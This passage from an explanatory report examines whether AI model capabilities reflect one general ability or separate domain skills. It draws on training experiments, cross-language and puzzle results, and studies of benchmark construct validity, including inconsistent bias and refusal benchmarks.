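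Epoch AI treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) still lists the question as open.

One test would be to measure an unusual skill that no developer had trained for. Scores on it should follow the general component in the deep world but not in the contingent one. This test is difficult for outsiders because they don't know what the training data contain. Benchmarks that leading models do badly on also attract more attention, which could make capabilities look more separate than they are.

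Some results from Epoch AI suggest that models generalise broadly. Models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that they probably didn't practise, and on a large programming benchmark they do almost as well in rare languages as in common ones. These tasks still resemble the reasoning and programming that developers train for, so the results don't establish how far the skills extend.

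Training experiments provide a more direct test because they change one domain at a time. In the five-domain study, mathematics training greatly improved GPQA scores but hardly changed tool use, which improved with agent training. At least in this small model, then, some domains share an ability and others need their own training. If every skill depended on one ability, mathematics training should have improved tool use more, and it should not have affected GPQA if the skills were all separate.

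Comparisons between finished models can't isolate the effect of reward design because developers also differ in pretraining, model size, training data and the benchmarks they choose to optimise or report. Anthropic could have made Claude strong at agentic work by changing the rewards, adding more agentic prompts or selecting different pretraining text, and the second component could look the same in each case. To measure the effect of a reward, researchers need to train copies of one checkpoint on the same prompts with different rewards, as Yin and colleagues did.

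### Whether benchmarks measure different abilities

Every measure of concentration assumes that the benchmarks test distinct abilities. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) describes two checks of *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Convergent analysis checks whether scores correlate with scores for theoretically related abilities, and discriminant analysis checks whether they are uncorrelated with scores for distinct abilities. Averaging several reasoning benchmarks doesn't by itself produce a valid measure of reasoning.

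In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied similar checks to 56 benchmarks and 53 models, and kept 48 of the benchmarks for the main analysis. A knowledge benchmark and a reasoning benchmark often ranked models as similarly as two benchmarks of the same kind did. A single ability score per model also predicted answers to both kinds of question about as well as separate scores for knowledge and reasoning did.

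This means that scores from finished models can't reliably distinguish a gain in knowledge from a gain in reasoning. It doesn't prove that knowledge and reasoning are the same ability, because Desai and colleagues did not remove the general component first, and two distinct abilities can rise together if developers improve both.

Safety benchmarks had the opposite problem. Those meant to measure the same concept, such as bias or refusal, often ranked models differently. The benchmarks may measure poorly, or a word like "bias" may cover several distinct things.

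A benchmark's name can also be misleading. BBQ, a common test of bias, includes questions such as whether a man or a woman is strong when the text says only that they go to the gym together. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may choose the man, but so may a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

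In a joint analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. The clearest group consisted of benchmarks on which a language model judges free-form answers. If training with a reward model teaches a model to write in a style that such judges score highly, its scores could rise in several supposed domains at once, and a single change in style would look like a broad gain in capability.

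How researchers divide benchmarks into domains also affects the concentration index. If AIME 2024 and GPQA count as one reasoning domain, with their gains averaged, the index for mathematics training rises from 0.40 to 0.62, while the value for equal gains rises only from 0.20 to 0.25. For mixed training, the index rises from 0.24 to 0.29.
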